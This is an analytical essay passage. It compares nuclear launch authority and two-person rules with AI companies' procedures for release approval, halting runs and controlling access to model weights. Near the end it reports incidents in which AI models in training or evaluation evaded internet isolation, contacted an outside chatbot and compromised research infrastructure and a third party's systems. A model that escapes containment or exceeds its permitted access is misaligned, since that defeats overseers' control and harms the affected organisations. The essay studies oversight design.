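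General John Hyten, who later held the same command, described a similar exchange in Insinna's *Head of US nuke operations would push back on illegal launch order* (2017). If an order were illegal, he said, he would tell the president, the president would ask what would be legal, and Hyten would offer other options. His account assumes the president is willing to take advice.

Blair found these assurances unconvincing. The Pentagon war room, where the ranking officer on duty is normally a colonel, usually sends a launch order straight to the crews and to Strategic Command at the same time. If Strategic Command's commander tried to cancel the order, the cancellation would almost certainly arrive too late. He could object earlier, during the conference, but the president doesn't have to listen. The generals also spoke only of refusing illegal orders, but an order can be disastrous without being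 clearly illegal. Military lawyers have already approved the prepared strike plans for use in certain circumstances, so a president who picks one starts with a legal argument in his favour.

Kehler and Blair disagree less than they seem to. Kehler thinks it implausible that senior officers would simply carry out an unprovoked order, while Blair objects that nothing in the procedure guarantees them a chance to stop it. Greg Weaver, a former nuclear planner on the Joint Staff, worries more about a president "being erratic in a war" than about one who goes mad on an ordinary day. In a war, the president could readily answer the officers' questions. Weaver argues that a strike killing 7 million Russian civilians could count as proportionate if the president could show it would save 170 million Americans.

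### Proposals for a second key

Several lawmakers and scholars have proposed requiring someone else's agreement before the president can use nuclear weapons. Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu reintroduced such a bill in January 2025, and Representative Scott Peters introduced another that May. Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman, two national security scholars, published their own plan in 2017.

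| Proposal | Who must agree | What they decide | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markey and Lieu | Congress | Whether to use nuclear weapons | First use |
| Peters | The defence secretary, who certifies the order to Congress | Whether the order is valid and legal | First use |
| Betts and Waxman | The defence secretary and the attorney general, or people they designate | Whether the order is valid (defence secretary) and legal (attorney general) | Except "under conditions of enemy attack" |

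Only Markey and Lieu would add a key-holder who can refuse because a strike is a bad idea. Certifying that an order is valid is one more authentication check, confirming that the order came from the president. Blair sees some value in this as a defence against hackers forging an order. Certifying that an order is legal requires judgement, but the attorney general would have to approve a lawful order however unwise it was. Blair also warns that this legal check would become a rubber stamp unless lawyers worked out firm guidelines in advance.

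Blair also sees problems with the Markey–Lieu plan. Congress might take too long if a country such as North Korea seemed about to launch. And once Congress had authorized nuclear use, the president could still make a terrible decision weeks later, after the crisis had changed.

He proposes that Congress prohibit first use by law and that the defence secretary be required to consult congressional leaders closely about nuclear war plans, so that they could object before a crisis led to a launch order. He would also eliminate silo-based missiles and end launch on warning, because submarines can wait months for instructions. These last two changes would protect against false alarms better than a second key would, by giving the president time to find out whether an attack was real.

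### Objections and replies

Knight-Boyle concludes in her 2025 study for the Federation of American Scientists that proposals for two-person control "don't hold up under scrutiny". She objects partly on constitutional grounds, because the president commands the armed forces and Congress may not be able to limit how he uses them in a war that has already begun. A veto for the defence secretary would also let an unelected official overrule an elected president.

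Markey and Lieu reply that launching a nuclear weapon first is an obvious act of war, and the Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war. This argument is stronger for a strike that would start a war than for one during a war that Congress has already approved. Blair thinks Congress has considerable legal standing to prohibit first use, but he concedes that it may not be able to dictate the chain of command within the executive branch. He suggests that Congress instead withhold money for new nuclear weapons until the executive branch itself adds more people to the launch procedure. However, a later president could remove them.

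Knight-Boyle also doubts that a president's own appointee would be an effective check on him. Nixon's presidency provides evidence on both sides. Schlesinger tried to restrain Nixon despite being his appointee. In October 1973 Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general and his deputy both resigned rather than do it, but the next official in line carried out the order that same evening. A president with hours to spare can therefore keep going until he finds someone who agrees. But the refusals were public within hours and badly damaged Nixon. If a president had to dismiss the defence secretary before launching a nuclear strike, the strike would lose its secrecy and others would have time to react.

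The practical objections are that the two key-holders might disagree, or that the second might be dead or unreachable when an attack came, which could leave the country unable to respond. Betts and Waxman avoid most of these problems by exempting orders given under enemy attack and allowing designated substitutes. Substitutes work like the spare crews in a missile squadron, but they also give the president more people to ask if one refuses, so the designers would have to fix the order of succession in advance.

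The exemption requires someone to decide whether the country is under attack, and Knight-Boyle fears that an argument over this could delay a response or confuse the chain of command. A false alarm would also look like an attack, so the second key would not be required when the president was about to retaliate for an attack that had not happened.

Former defence secretary William Perry and policy analyst Tom Collina, much like Blair, would address false alarms by ending launch on warning and taking the land-based missiles off alert. Weaver objects that Minuteman guidance systems were designed to run continuously and often fail when technicians switch them back on. He also fears that in a crisis the United States and Russia would race to put their missiles back on alert, and that whichever country finished first might be tempted to strike.

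Knight-Boyle ends by suggesting that sole authority may be the best available system while nuclear weapons exist, and that only eliminating them would remove the risk. Her practical objections are convincing for retaliation, where minutes matter and a failure to respond could weaken deterrence. They are much weaker for a first strike that the president is not forced to order. If a second official wrongly blocked such a strike, the United States would still have its conventional forces and could still retaliate.

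### The Iran war and wider nuclear options

On 28 February 2026, Trump ordered a joint attack with Israel on Iran without approval from Congress (Mascaro, 2026, *War powers debate intensifies after Trump orders attack on Iran without approval*). Many Democrats called the operation illegal. In September, another Senate attempt to stop the war failed, and the advocacy group NIAC Action asked a court to declare the war unconstitutional (Hurowitz, 2026, *Congress Failed Again to Stop Trump’s Iran War*).

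The war revived the debate about sole authority. Trump ruled out a nuclear strike at the start of September, when he called a reporter's question about it stupid (Hilotin, *Trump snaps at question about nuking Iran*), and again in mid-October (Benari, *Trump rules out nuclear strike on Iran*, 2026). At the end of October, more than 200 groups still asked Congress to prevent a nuclear attack (Common Dreams, *200+ Global Groups Implore Congress to Prevent Trump Nuclear Attack on Iran*, 2026). Days later the broadcaster Tucker Carlson claimed that a nuclear strike might be imminent, but he offered no evidence, according to Cole's *Trump threatens to give Iran "the hammer" as Carlson alleges nuclear plot* (2026). By then the fighting had stopped, though without a peace deal.

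Carlson's claim is no reason to think that Trump was planning a nuclear strike. But Trump's assurances did not bind him, and he could have ordered one without anyone's agreement.

The war also shows why it matters who has to win a vote in Congress. At present, members who want to stop a president's war need a majority in both houses, and two-thirds of each if he vetoes the measure. Under the Markey–Lieu bill, a president who wanted to use nuclear weapons first would need the majority instead. A president who had started a conventional war without asking Congress might ignore such a law as well. Even then, the officers in the war room would only need to know whether Congress had voted, which is easier than judging for themselves whether a strike was proportionate.

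Meanwhile, the Pentagon has been giving the president more nuclear options. It is revising its guidance to emphasize tactical weapons and limited strikes, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026). Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, said in August that he wanted "credible, rational nuclear options" for regional conflicts in which the stakes for the United States are limited. He also told the Senate that the number of options was increasing, according to testimony published in Klippenstein's *Trump's Finger Gets Closer to Nuclear Button* (2026). Admiral Richard Correll, the head of Strategic Command, says the purpose is to deter adversaries from using such weapons themselves.

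If Correll is right, the change could make nuclear war less likely. But it would also weaken an informal check on the president. Blair notes that a strike from the existing plans takes minutes to carry out, while a newly devised one could take hours or days. During that time, planners and lawyers at several headquarters have to work on it, and any of them can raise concerns. If planners prepare a limited strike in advance, a president could order it without this delay. Blair and colleagues also warn that after a limited strike, crews and commanders may be left holding codes for further strikes.

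Neither the Markey–Lieu bill nor the Peters bill has become law. Resistbot's *One Person Can Start a Nuclear War*, a petition urging Congress to advance the Markey–Lieu bill, says the bill has no Republican cosponsors in either chamber. Both bills will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them, as Markey and Lieu did in 2019 and 2025.

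## Cases in which several people had to consent

Some other nuclear-armed states reportedly involve more than one person in the decision to use nuclear weapons, which the United States leaves to its president, but the evidence is thin. *The Finger on the Button* (Lewis and Tertrais, 2019) compares all nine nuclear-armed states, but for several of them it could not establish whether the second person may refuse an order or only confirm that it is genuine.

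| State | On the public record | Reported without proof |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | The president decides | The defence minister and the chief of the General Staff must each contribute to the authorization |
| Pakistan | An authority of ministers and senior officers controls the weapons | It decides by consensus or, failing that, by majority |
| India | A council of ministers authorizes use, but the final decision is the prime minister's alone | The prime minister cannot release weapons without the national security adviser |
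| Israel | The government decides on war, with exceptions for urgent cases | The prime minister needs the defence minister's agreement, and perhaps that of military chiefs |

Russia has two or three briefcase terminals, known as Chegets, for preparing an authorization to use nuclear weapons. The president and the defence minister reportedly have one each, and the chief of the General Staff probably has a third. The General Staff holds the codes and sends the launch order, so a Cheget cannot launch weapons directly. Valery Yarynich, who wrote a standard work on Russian nuclear command, said that the three men prepare the authorization "together". According to Blair, the Soviet president and defence minister sent separate codes, which the chief of the General Staff combined with his own. If that is still the procedure, a Russian president cannot complete an authorization without two other people.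 But he appoints both of them, and nobody outside the system seems to know whether they could lawfully refuse.

Pakistan comes closest to a committee vote. Under a 2010 law, its National Command Authority consists of five ministers, including the prime minister, and four senior officers. Pakistani accounts differ on how it would vote. The authority endorsed unanimity in 2003, but General Khalid Kidwai, who ran the division that manages the weapons, said in 2008 that a majority would be enough if the members could not agree.

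By Lewis and Tertrais's count, five civilians and five officers would sit on the Pakistani committee that handles nuclear use. They still say the military has a majority there, and for that reason suspect it would decide in practice. The military's long record of ruling the country is a better reason for the suspicion. The 2010 law also allows the prime minister, after consulting the authority, to delegate its powers to two senior officers, who may pass them on to "any employee". A voting rule gives little protection in a war if the prime minister has already delegated the decision. In November 2025 a constitutional amendment abolished one of the four military posts and put the army chief over all the armed services, so the remaining officers' votes are probably less independent than they were.

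India has moved towards a single decision-maker, at least on paper. In 2003 the government announced that only a Political Council chaired by the prime minister could authorize nuclear use. The armed forces' 2017 doctrine leaves the ultimate decision "solely with the prime minister". India also used to keep its warheads with civilian scientific agencies until an order came, so the military could not have used them on its own. According to the same doctrine, a military command now controls both the warheads and the missiles.

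Israel has never acknowledged having nuclear weapons. The most detailed claim about its procedures comes from the journalist Seymour Hersh, who wrote in 1991 that a launch needed three keys from the top civilian and military leadership. Lewis and Tertrais do not know whether this was ever correct. Israeli prime ministers have often served as their own defence ministers, and one person might then hold two of the keys. Pakistan's rule for this problem is that a deputy takes a ministry's seat if the prime minister also runs that ministry.

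Lewis and Tertrais found little evidence that adversaries take a nuclear threat less seriously when the state making it decides collectively. This only somewhat weakens the objection that a second key would undermine deterrence, because no leader of such a state is known to have asked for a nuclear strike and been refused.

### The submarine B-59

The most famous refusal took place on the Soviet submarine B-59 during the Cuban missile crisis. In the usual version, three officers had to agree before the submarine could fire its nuclear torpedo. Two agreed, but Vasily Arkhipov refused. National Geographic's *You (and almost everyone you know) owe your life to this man* tells the story this way but warns that the details are controversial.

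B-59 was one of four diesel submarines that left northern Russia for Cuba on 1 October 1962, each carrying one nuclear torpedo. By 27 October American warships had surrounded it and were dropping practice depth charges to make it surface. The United States had told the Soviet government about this signal, but according to the National Security Archive (2012), the submarine commanders said the message never reached them. B-59's batteries were almost flat. Most compartments were at 45 to 50 °C, men were fainting from the bad air, and the captain, Valentin Savitsky, could not contact Moscow.

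In the National Security Archive's *Recollections of Vadim Orlov (USSR Submarine B-59)*, Orlov, who led the radio intercept team on board, recalls that Savitsky ordered the officer in charge of the nuclear torpedo to make it ready. Savitsky shouted that the war might already have started and said, "We will die, but we will sink them all." By Orlov's account, he then controlled his anger, consulted Arkhipov and the political officer, Ivan Maslennikov, and decided to surface. Orlov does not mention a vote or a veto.

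Other accounts place the greatest danger after B-59 had surfaced that night. American aircraft flew 20 to 30 metres above the conning tower, shone searchlights on it and fired past the submarine. Ryurik Ketov, the captain of another of the four submarines, said that Savitsky thought he was under attack. Savitsky ordered an urgent dive and called for the nuclear torpedo, but a signals officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow way down. Arkhipov, still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signalling, called Savitsky back and calmed him.

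Savitsky may have given the order twice, once under water and once on the surface, according to the historian Serhii Plokhy's reconstruction, as summarized in Peace News. Plokhy draws on the memories of two more of B-59's officers.

The sources also disagree about how close the crew came to firing the torpedo. According to the National Security Archive's 2022 review of the evidence, the order given on the surface never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo. But in Arms Control Wonk's *Another Book on the Cuban Missile Crisis*, a review of Plokhy's book, an officer passes on an order to prepare for firing, and Savitsky later has the torpedo doors closed.

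Neither Orlov nor Ketov saw the exchange on the tower. Arkhipov did, but he is known to have spoken about it in public only once, at a Moscow conference in 1997, after Savitsky had died. He claimed no credit in the speech, which was published as *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations*. He said that the searchlights had blinded Savitsky, who was physically unable to give orders, and that by the time Savitsky could see again, it was clear that the aircraft was firing past the submarine. Arkhipov was angry that a newspaper had revealed the incident and wanted to protect the navy's reputation, so his silence about the torpedo is weak evidence that nothing happened.

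### Did Arkhipov have to agree?

The sources give at least four versions of who could authorize the torpedo:

- **The defence minister.** The Russian journalist Alexander Mozgovoi, who interviewed 17 veteran submarine officers, wrote that firing it required a special order from the minister. Drent (2003), in *Confrontation in the Sargasso Sea*, reports this and finds a rival account, which relies on invented dialogue, less credible.
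- **The captain.** According to the National Security Archive's 2012 account, the captains had oral instructions to use the torpedo if the Americans attacked and holed the hull.
- **The captain and the political officer.** The National Interest's *Did You Know?* (2020) adds that Arkhipov was entitled to a say because he happened to be on board.
- **All three officers.** In Arms Control Wonk's review, the three had agreed among themselves to vote, but the reviewer notes that Plokhy does not confirm a vote.

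On present evidence, Arkhipov's consent was probably not a formal requirement. Neither Orlov's recollections nor Arkhipov's speech mentions a rule that three officers had to consent. Arkhipov could naturally have mentioned one when he quoted a written instruction on when a captain could use conventional weapons. He was chief of staff of the four submarines' brigade, and he seems to have used his standing and judgement rather than a veto. The Soviet records of the operation could settle the question, but they are still classified.

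Arkhipov's presence on that particular submarine was only partly due to chance. The brigade was moving to a new base in Cuba, and Drent notes that it had spread its staff officers among the four boats. The brigade had therefore planned for a senior officer from outside the crew to be aboard, though not as a check on the captain. Chance decided which officer it was, so Sherwin, in *The Cuban Missile Crisis Revisited*, is only partly right to attribute the outcome to luck.

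Sherwin also writes that in every version the torpedo would have been fired if Arkhipov had not intervened. But in Orlov's version Savitsky controlled himself before he consulted anyone, and in Arkhipov's version Savitsky never gave the order.

If Ketov's account is accurate, it shows why a second person can help even without a formal veto. Arkhipov was still on the tower and could read the American signal, while Savitsky was trying to get below. If both had gone down at once, they would probably both have mistakenly believed they were under attack.

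### The Okinawa account

In a disputed story from the same weekend, one officer's judgement was also decisive. In October 2015 the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* published an article by Aaron Tovish, a disarmament campaigner, based on the memories of John Bordne, a US Air Force veteran. Bordne said that his crew on the Japanese island of Okinawa had received an order to launch nuclear-armed Mace cruise missiles, and that the codes in it matched. The senior launch officer, Captain William Bassett, was suspicious because US forces were not at the highest state of alert, as they should have been before a launch, and because some of the targets were outside the Soviet Union. Another launch officer wanted to go ahead. Bassett sent two armed airmen to stop him, by shooting him if necessary, and telephoned his superiors, who cancelled the order.

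That December the military newspaper *Stars and Stripes* reported that other veterans of the Okinawa missile force denied that any such order had come and disputed Bordne's description of the launch procedures. Bassett had died before Tovish's article appeared, and no published document confirms the order.

The lack of documents is weak evidence against the story, since the Air Force would have kept such an incident secret. The other veterans' denials are stronger evidence, because a launch order to several crews would have left many witnesses. The story is best treated as unproven. If it did happen, it was a common-cause error, because whoever sent the mistaken order had access to valid codes, so every crew's check would have passed.

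### The August 1991 coup

In August 1991 senior Soviet officials tried to seize power from President Mikhail Gorbachev and held him for three days at his holiday residence in Crimea. Three people then had Cheget terminals: Gorbachev, the defence minister, Dmitry Yazov, and the chief of the General Staff, Mikhail Moiseyev. Yazov was one of the plotters. Tsypkin (2004), in *Adventures of the "Nuclear Briefcase"*, says Moiseyev supported the plot too, but the Los Angeles Times (1991) retracted the same claim a day after printing it because nobody had established that it was true.

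Tsypkin translates testimony that Russian prosecutors collected after the coup. At 4:32 p.m. on 18 August, the officers who looked after Gorbachev's terminal lost all but one of their communication links, and the last failed soon afterwards. A general involved in the plot told the watch commander that this was how it should be and that it would last 24 hours. The next morning guards turned away the relief crew. The General Staff then ordered the officers to bring the terminal back to Moscow, and its memory was wiped. Gorbachev could no longer authorize a nuclear response to an attack.

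The plotters do not seem to have gained the power that Gorbachev lost. Colonel Viktor Boldyrev, who ran the General Staff division responsible for the terminals, testified that disconnecting the president's terminal disabled the whole command system for the strategic forces. Operators in Moscow deactivated the other two terminals. There is no evidence that Gennady Yanaev, the vice-president whom the plotters put in Gorbachev's place, ever received one. The heads of the rocket forces, navy and air force reportedly agreed among themselves to block any nuclear order from the plotters.

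However, Yuri Maslyukov, who oversaw the defence industry, said the General Staff could still have launched a retaliatory strike without the president. According to The Moscow Times, Moiseyev similarly told an Italian newspaper that he was in complete control of the arsenal and had shut the politicians out. Boldyrev and Maslyukov could both be right if Boldyrev meant the normal channel and the General Staff had another. In that case, the three terminals would have restrained the politicians but not the generals.

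Dividing control therefore probably made misuse by the civilian plotters harder, but it also left it unclear who was in charge. As far as is known, nobody tried to launch a weapon, so the barriers were never tested. US senator Sam Nunn questioned Gorbachev about nuclear control on 2 September and was not reassured, according to the National Security Archive (2021).

Tsypkin thinks the weakness was political rather than technical. The KGB, the Soviet security service, ran the president's telephone lines, and the officers guarding his terminal were too used to obeying it to resist. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president, later broke up the KGB. By 2004 the president's communications belonged to a service that answered only to him, which protects him from being cut off but does not restrain him.

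### What zero unauthorized detonations can show

No known unauthorized nuclear detonation has occurred in the 64 years since Kennedy ordered locks for the weapons in NATO's commands (NSAM 160). How much can we infer from this about the risk?

Suppose the chance of such a detonation is p in any year, and the years are independent. The chance of 64 years without one is then (1 − p)^64. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives the highest value of p consistent with the record at the usual 95 percent confidence level. The rule of three approximates this upper bound as 3/n for n years without an event, which here is 3/64, or about 4.7 percent a year.

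The figure of 4.7 percent a year is an upper limit, so the true risk may be far lower. But a risk that high would make a detonation more likely than not within 15 years, so the record alone is not very reassuring.

Counting weapons instead of years makes the evidence look larger without adding any information. If the world had an average of 20,000 weapons over the period, the record would cover 1.28 million weapon-years, and the upper bound would fall to about 2.3 in a million per weapon per year. Multiplying that by 20,000 weapons gives the same 4.7 percent a year.

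A comparison with earlier years also does not show what the safeguards achieved. The 17 years before NSAM 160 passed without an unauthorized detonation, although weapons had few locks or none. Even at a risk of 2 percent a year, the chance of getting through those years safely would have been 71 percent. Britain has never fitted PALs to its own weapons and has had no unauthorized detonation either. Britain's record does not show that the locks are useless, because a small arsenal with carefully chosen crews might have gone just as long without an incident, with or without locks.

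The yearly risk of a detonation depends on how often someone tries to set off a weapon and how often the safeguards fail to stop them. If someone makes a serious attempt once every ten years and the safeguards stop 99 percent of attempts, the risk is 0.1 percent a year. The risk is the same if an attempt comes only once in a thousand years and the safeguards stop none. In both cases, the chance of 64 years without a detonation is about 94 percent, so the record does not show whether the safeguards stop almost every attempt or none.

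It is hard to separate the effects of the individual safeguards because the United States introduced two-person rules, reliability screening and coded locks within a few years of one another, often for the same forces. Screening may have removed people who would otherwise have tried to use a weapon without authorization, leaving fewer attempts for the two-person rule to stop. Most people with access to a weapon may never have wanted to use it without orders, and some dangerous moments may have ended well by luck.

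The count also leaves out authorized uses, which include some of the worst possibilities. If B-59's captain really had oral permission to fire when the submarine was attacked and its hull was breached, firing a nuclear torpedo then would have been authorized. So would a strike that a president ordered because of a false alarm.

Records of what happened when people made mistakes or tried to get around the rules, as at Minot, are more informative. A safeguard's design can also be evidence. For example, withholding the unlock code from Minuteman crews restrains them whether or not anyone has ever been tempted to launch.

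## Who must approve a release inside an AI company

Several AI companies have published their rules for approving a frontier model, so outsiders can examine them much as they can a launch procedure. A company has to decide whether to train the model, whether to let its own staff use it, and whether to release it.

### OpenAI's chain of approval

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has the most explicit rules. They cover models that could contribute to "severe harm", meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI tracks abilities in biology and chemistry, in cybersecurity, and in improving AI itself. A model rated "High" needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and one rated "Critical" also needs them during development.

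A release goes through four steps:

1. Staff report on what the model can do and on the planned safeguards.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, reviews the reports. It can recommend deployment, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards inadequate and suggest changes.
3. The chief executive, or someone he designates, decides whether to go ahead and accepts any remaining risk.
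4. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision and demand information, and the board can reverse it.

The advisory group has no veto and, in the framework's wording, cannot "filibuster". The chief executive or his designate appoints its members for one-year terms, chooses its chair, and can decide without it.

The board is a stronger check, but the chief executive does not have to wait for its approval. When OpenAI set up its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, the committee included the chief executive, Sam Altman, so he would have been reviewing his own decisions (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Forms Safety Committee as It Trains New Frontier Model*). Later that year, OpenAI made it an independent oversight committee led by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist, with authority to delay a release (OpenAI, *An update on our safety & security practices*). When OpenAI restructured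 in 2025, the attorney general of Delaware said the committee could halt a release even if the company's own thresholds allowed it. The directors must consider only OpenAI's mission when they make safety decisions, which the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) regards as the most important concession in the restructuring.

A board's power over a chief executive can be weaker than it looks. In November 2023 OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman. Almost all the staff threatened to leave, and within five days he was back and most of the directors who had dismissed him were leaving the board. A director who wants to block a release will probably remember this, even though the dispute was not about a particular release.

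### From training to staff use to release

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, issued on 18 November 2026, extends the approvals to earlier stages. A model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to staff use and another before release. Each review covers the model and its safeguards. The advisory group may examine the decisions and the board's committee oversees them, according to a news report in 日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

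During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it does not yet trust a model's training to prevent harm by itself. Frontier training runs have no internet connection. Before staff can use a model for ordinary work, the company tests its behaviour and how easily monitors can detect misbehaviour. After that, the model may have access to the internet and to the company's internal messages and source code. OpenAI describes this step as a large change in risk, although no customer has yet seen the model. For public release, it adds tests, including outside testing of its most capable models.

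A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Aviation and nuclear power already use them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that structured safety documentation should be a condition of continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. It calls full safety cases an aspiration, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

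A second reviewer who has a safety case can judge whether the evidence supports a release and object if it doesn't, whereas a Minuteman crew can check only whether an order is authentic. But the reviewer depends on that evidence. In July 2026 OpenAI gave some staff access to a model that could work on a task for a long time, then paused access because the model failed in ways that pre-deployment tests had missed (OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026)). Several reviewers relying on those tests would all have missed the same failures.

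The rules can also change. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI must halt development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that in August 2026 the company was rewriting the framework because its next model, Astra, was close to the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that the model had met the threshold and would need stronger safeguards.

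This was not necessarily an evasion, since OpenAI had said in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. However, the advisory group only makes recommendations about changes to the framework, as it does about releases, so the chief executive has the final say on both the standard and whether a model meets it. A rival's release can also weaken OpenAI's approvals, because another clause lets the company relax its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without them. OpenAI may do so only if this doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk, and it must announce the change and remain more protective than the rival.

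### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta

At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, the 2025 version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* gave the final decision to two people, the chief executive and an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer. Staff first compiled a report on the new model's capabilities, with a recommendation on deployment. If the two chose to proceed, they had to inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that has the power to elect directors and no financial stake in the company. Staff could report breaches of the policy to the officer anonymously.

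This comes closer to a two-person decision than OpenAI's procedure does. But the policy had no rule for disagreements between the chief executive and the officer, and the officer was a senior colleague rather than an outsider.

In its first policy, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if the necessary safeguards weren't ready, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In February 2026 the company replaced that approach and dropped its promise to pause even if competitors don't. It now publishes risk reports, and in April it gave the Trust the power to request outside review of them and to approve the company's choice of reviewers. These powers help the Trust learn of a danger but don't let it veto a release. The Trust's strongest power is still choosing directors, which is too slow to stop a launch planned for next week.

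Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework requires a safety case when a model reaches one of its critical capability levels. A company governance body must find the safety case adequate before general release and, for some capabilities, before large-scale internal use. An earlier version named internal councils that could make such decisions. The framework does not specify how the governance body's members vote or what happens if the chief executive disagrees.

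Meta, by contrast, released the weights of its Llama models. Under its 2025 framework, it would keep a high-risk model inside the company and stop developing one whose critical risks it could not reduce. Researchers assessed the risk, and "senior-level decision-makers" reviewed their work.

| Company | Who recommends | Who decides | Can the chief executive overrule? | What the board can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
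| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a designate | Yes | Reverse the decision |
| Anthropic (2025 policy) | Staff, in a capability report | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | No rule for disagreement | Hears of the decision before the company proceeds |
| Google DeepMind | Staff, in a safety case | A company governance body | Not specified | Not specified |
| Meta (2025 framework) | Researchers | Senior decision-makers | Not specified | Not specified |

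A board with the power to reverse a release can withdraw a hosted model but cannot recall open weights once they are published, so approval beforehand matters more for an open-weight release.

### The chief executive and the president

OpenAI's chief executive can approve a release even if his advisers object, just as the US president can order a nuclear launch without his advisers' agreement. The chief executive also appoints the advisory group, so it has the same weakness that Knight-Boyle saw in giving a veto to the defence secretary, whom the president appoints.

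The resemblance is weaker in other ways. A company usually plans a release over weeks or months, not minutes, so a board committee has time to read the evidence. The company can also give the committee a real veto without the risk that an enemy will strike first. OpenAI's directors can reverse the chief executive's decision, whereas nobody has the authority to overrule a president's launch order. Engineers who object to a release can resign, while a launch officer who disobeys a lawful order faces a court martial.

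The case for sole authority over nuclear launches therefore does little to justify letting one person approve a release at an AI company. The chief executive may still need to act alone in an emergency, but an emergency is more likely to require stopping a model than releasing one.

### Several to start, one to stop

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) compares AI releases with the poll before a rocket launch, in which a controller asks each station in turn whether to proceed and a single "no-go" holds the rocket.

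Suppose five people watch a training run. Each has a 60 percent chance of noticing if the run is dangerous and a 2 percent chance of raising a false alarm if it is safe. These figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that the five judge independently.

| Votes needed to stop | Dangerous run continues | Safe run stops |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 1% | 10% |
| 3 of 5 | 32% | 1 in 13,000 |

If one run in a hundred is dangerous, letting anyone stop a run causes about 31 more unnecessary stops for each additional dangerous run it catches. That tradeoff is worthwhile if a stop wastes a day of computing and the danger is a serious breach, but it would not be for a nuclear force under attack, whose commanders fear that one mistaken officer could block retaliation.

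The rule also has to cover restarting. If any one person can restart the run, the most optimistic person can undo a stop. Restarting should therefore need the same approvals as starting, with a deadline for review so that one pessimistic person can't delay a project indefinitely.

OpenAI introduced a central halt system, Control Room, on 9 November 2026, according to its newsroom page *Safety*. After an order to halt a research job, the system stops the model's output within 35 seconds. It acts on the infrastructure that runs the model, so it works even if a researcher's own program has no stop function. 日本時事新聞 reports that the delay comes from rechecking stored permissions and that OpenAI is trying to eliminate it.

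For frontier research jobs, output also stops if Control Room, the halt system, fails. OpenAI can allow this because a training run, unlike Strategic Air Command's missiles, does not have to go ahead no matter what.

A fast switch does not make people decide faster. On 20 September 2026 an agent in training found a limited way onto the internet and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began looking into it three minutes later, but the job ran for another two and a half hours before it was stopped. In August OpenAI had announced that it would halt a flagged process unless staff showed within 30 minutes that the alert was false (eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026)). Either the rule did not yet cover this job, staff thought the alert was false, or they failed to act on it in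 time. Control Room would help with the last few seconds or minutes of such a delay, and perhaps with finding the right job to stop, but it would not help someone who was unsure whether to stop the job.

After the September incident, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added barriers at two independent layers. This is good evidence that the company is willing to stop. It also has teams of its own models continually test whether its isolation can be broken. In 2025, however, it had given safety drills lower priority than this kind of continuous testing. Testing can find a hole in a barrier, but only a drill shows whether the people on duty know who may order a halt and are willing to do it.

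Companies can also disagree about whether similar risks justify stopping. Days before OpenAI announced its pause in August, Anthropic argued that it didn't need to pause while its safeguards held, citing a 186-page risk report (The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*). A rule that lets anyone inside a company stop its work has no effect on its competitors.

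### Two people for access to the weights

These companies come closest to a two-person rule in how they control access to a model's weights. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, lists "multi-party approval" among the protections for unreleased weights, along with encryption, monitoring and detailed logs. Anthropic introduced two-party authorization for access to weights in 2025, when it tightened security for a new generation of models.

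In such a system, an employee who wants to copy or move the weights submits a request, and someone else must approve it before the software grants access. This prevents an employee acting alone, or an outsider with one employee's stolen login, from taking the model. Of the four nuclear dangers, the approval requirement addresses unauthorized use by an insider. It may also catch an honest mistake, such as copying the weights to the wrong place.

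Two-party control of model weights does not prevent an authorized release that turns out to be unwise. If the chief executive has approved publication, the second person's job is to confirm that the request is genuine, like a launch officer checking codes. A company could have excellent two-party control and still leave the release decision to one person.

The nuclear rule also requires the second person to be able to detect a wrong act. OpenAI's framework does not specify what an approver must know or how many approvers must agree. An engineer who approves dozens of routine requests a day may stop reading them, and would then provide little more protection than an untrained observer in a no-lone zone. OpenAI screens its personnel and monitors them for unusual activity, which is a less strict version of the military's reliability programme.

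Every route to the weights must also require approval. Two-party control can restrain an AI system only if the system cannot act without approval. In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. No human directed the individual steps, so there was no request for a second person to refuse.

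### Approvals that companies skipped or rushed

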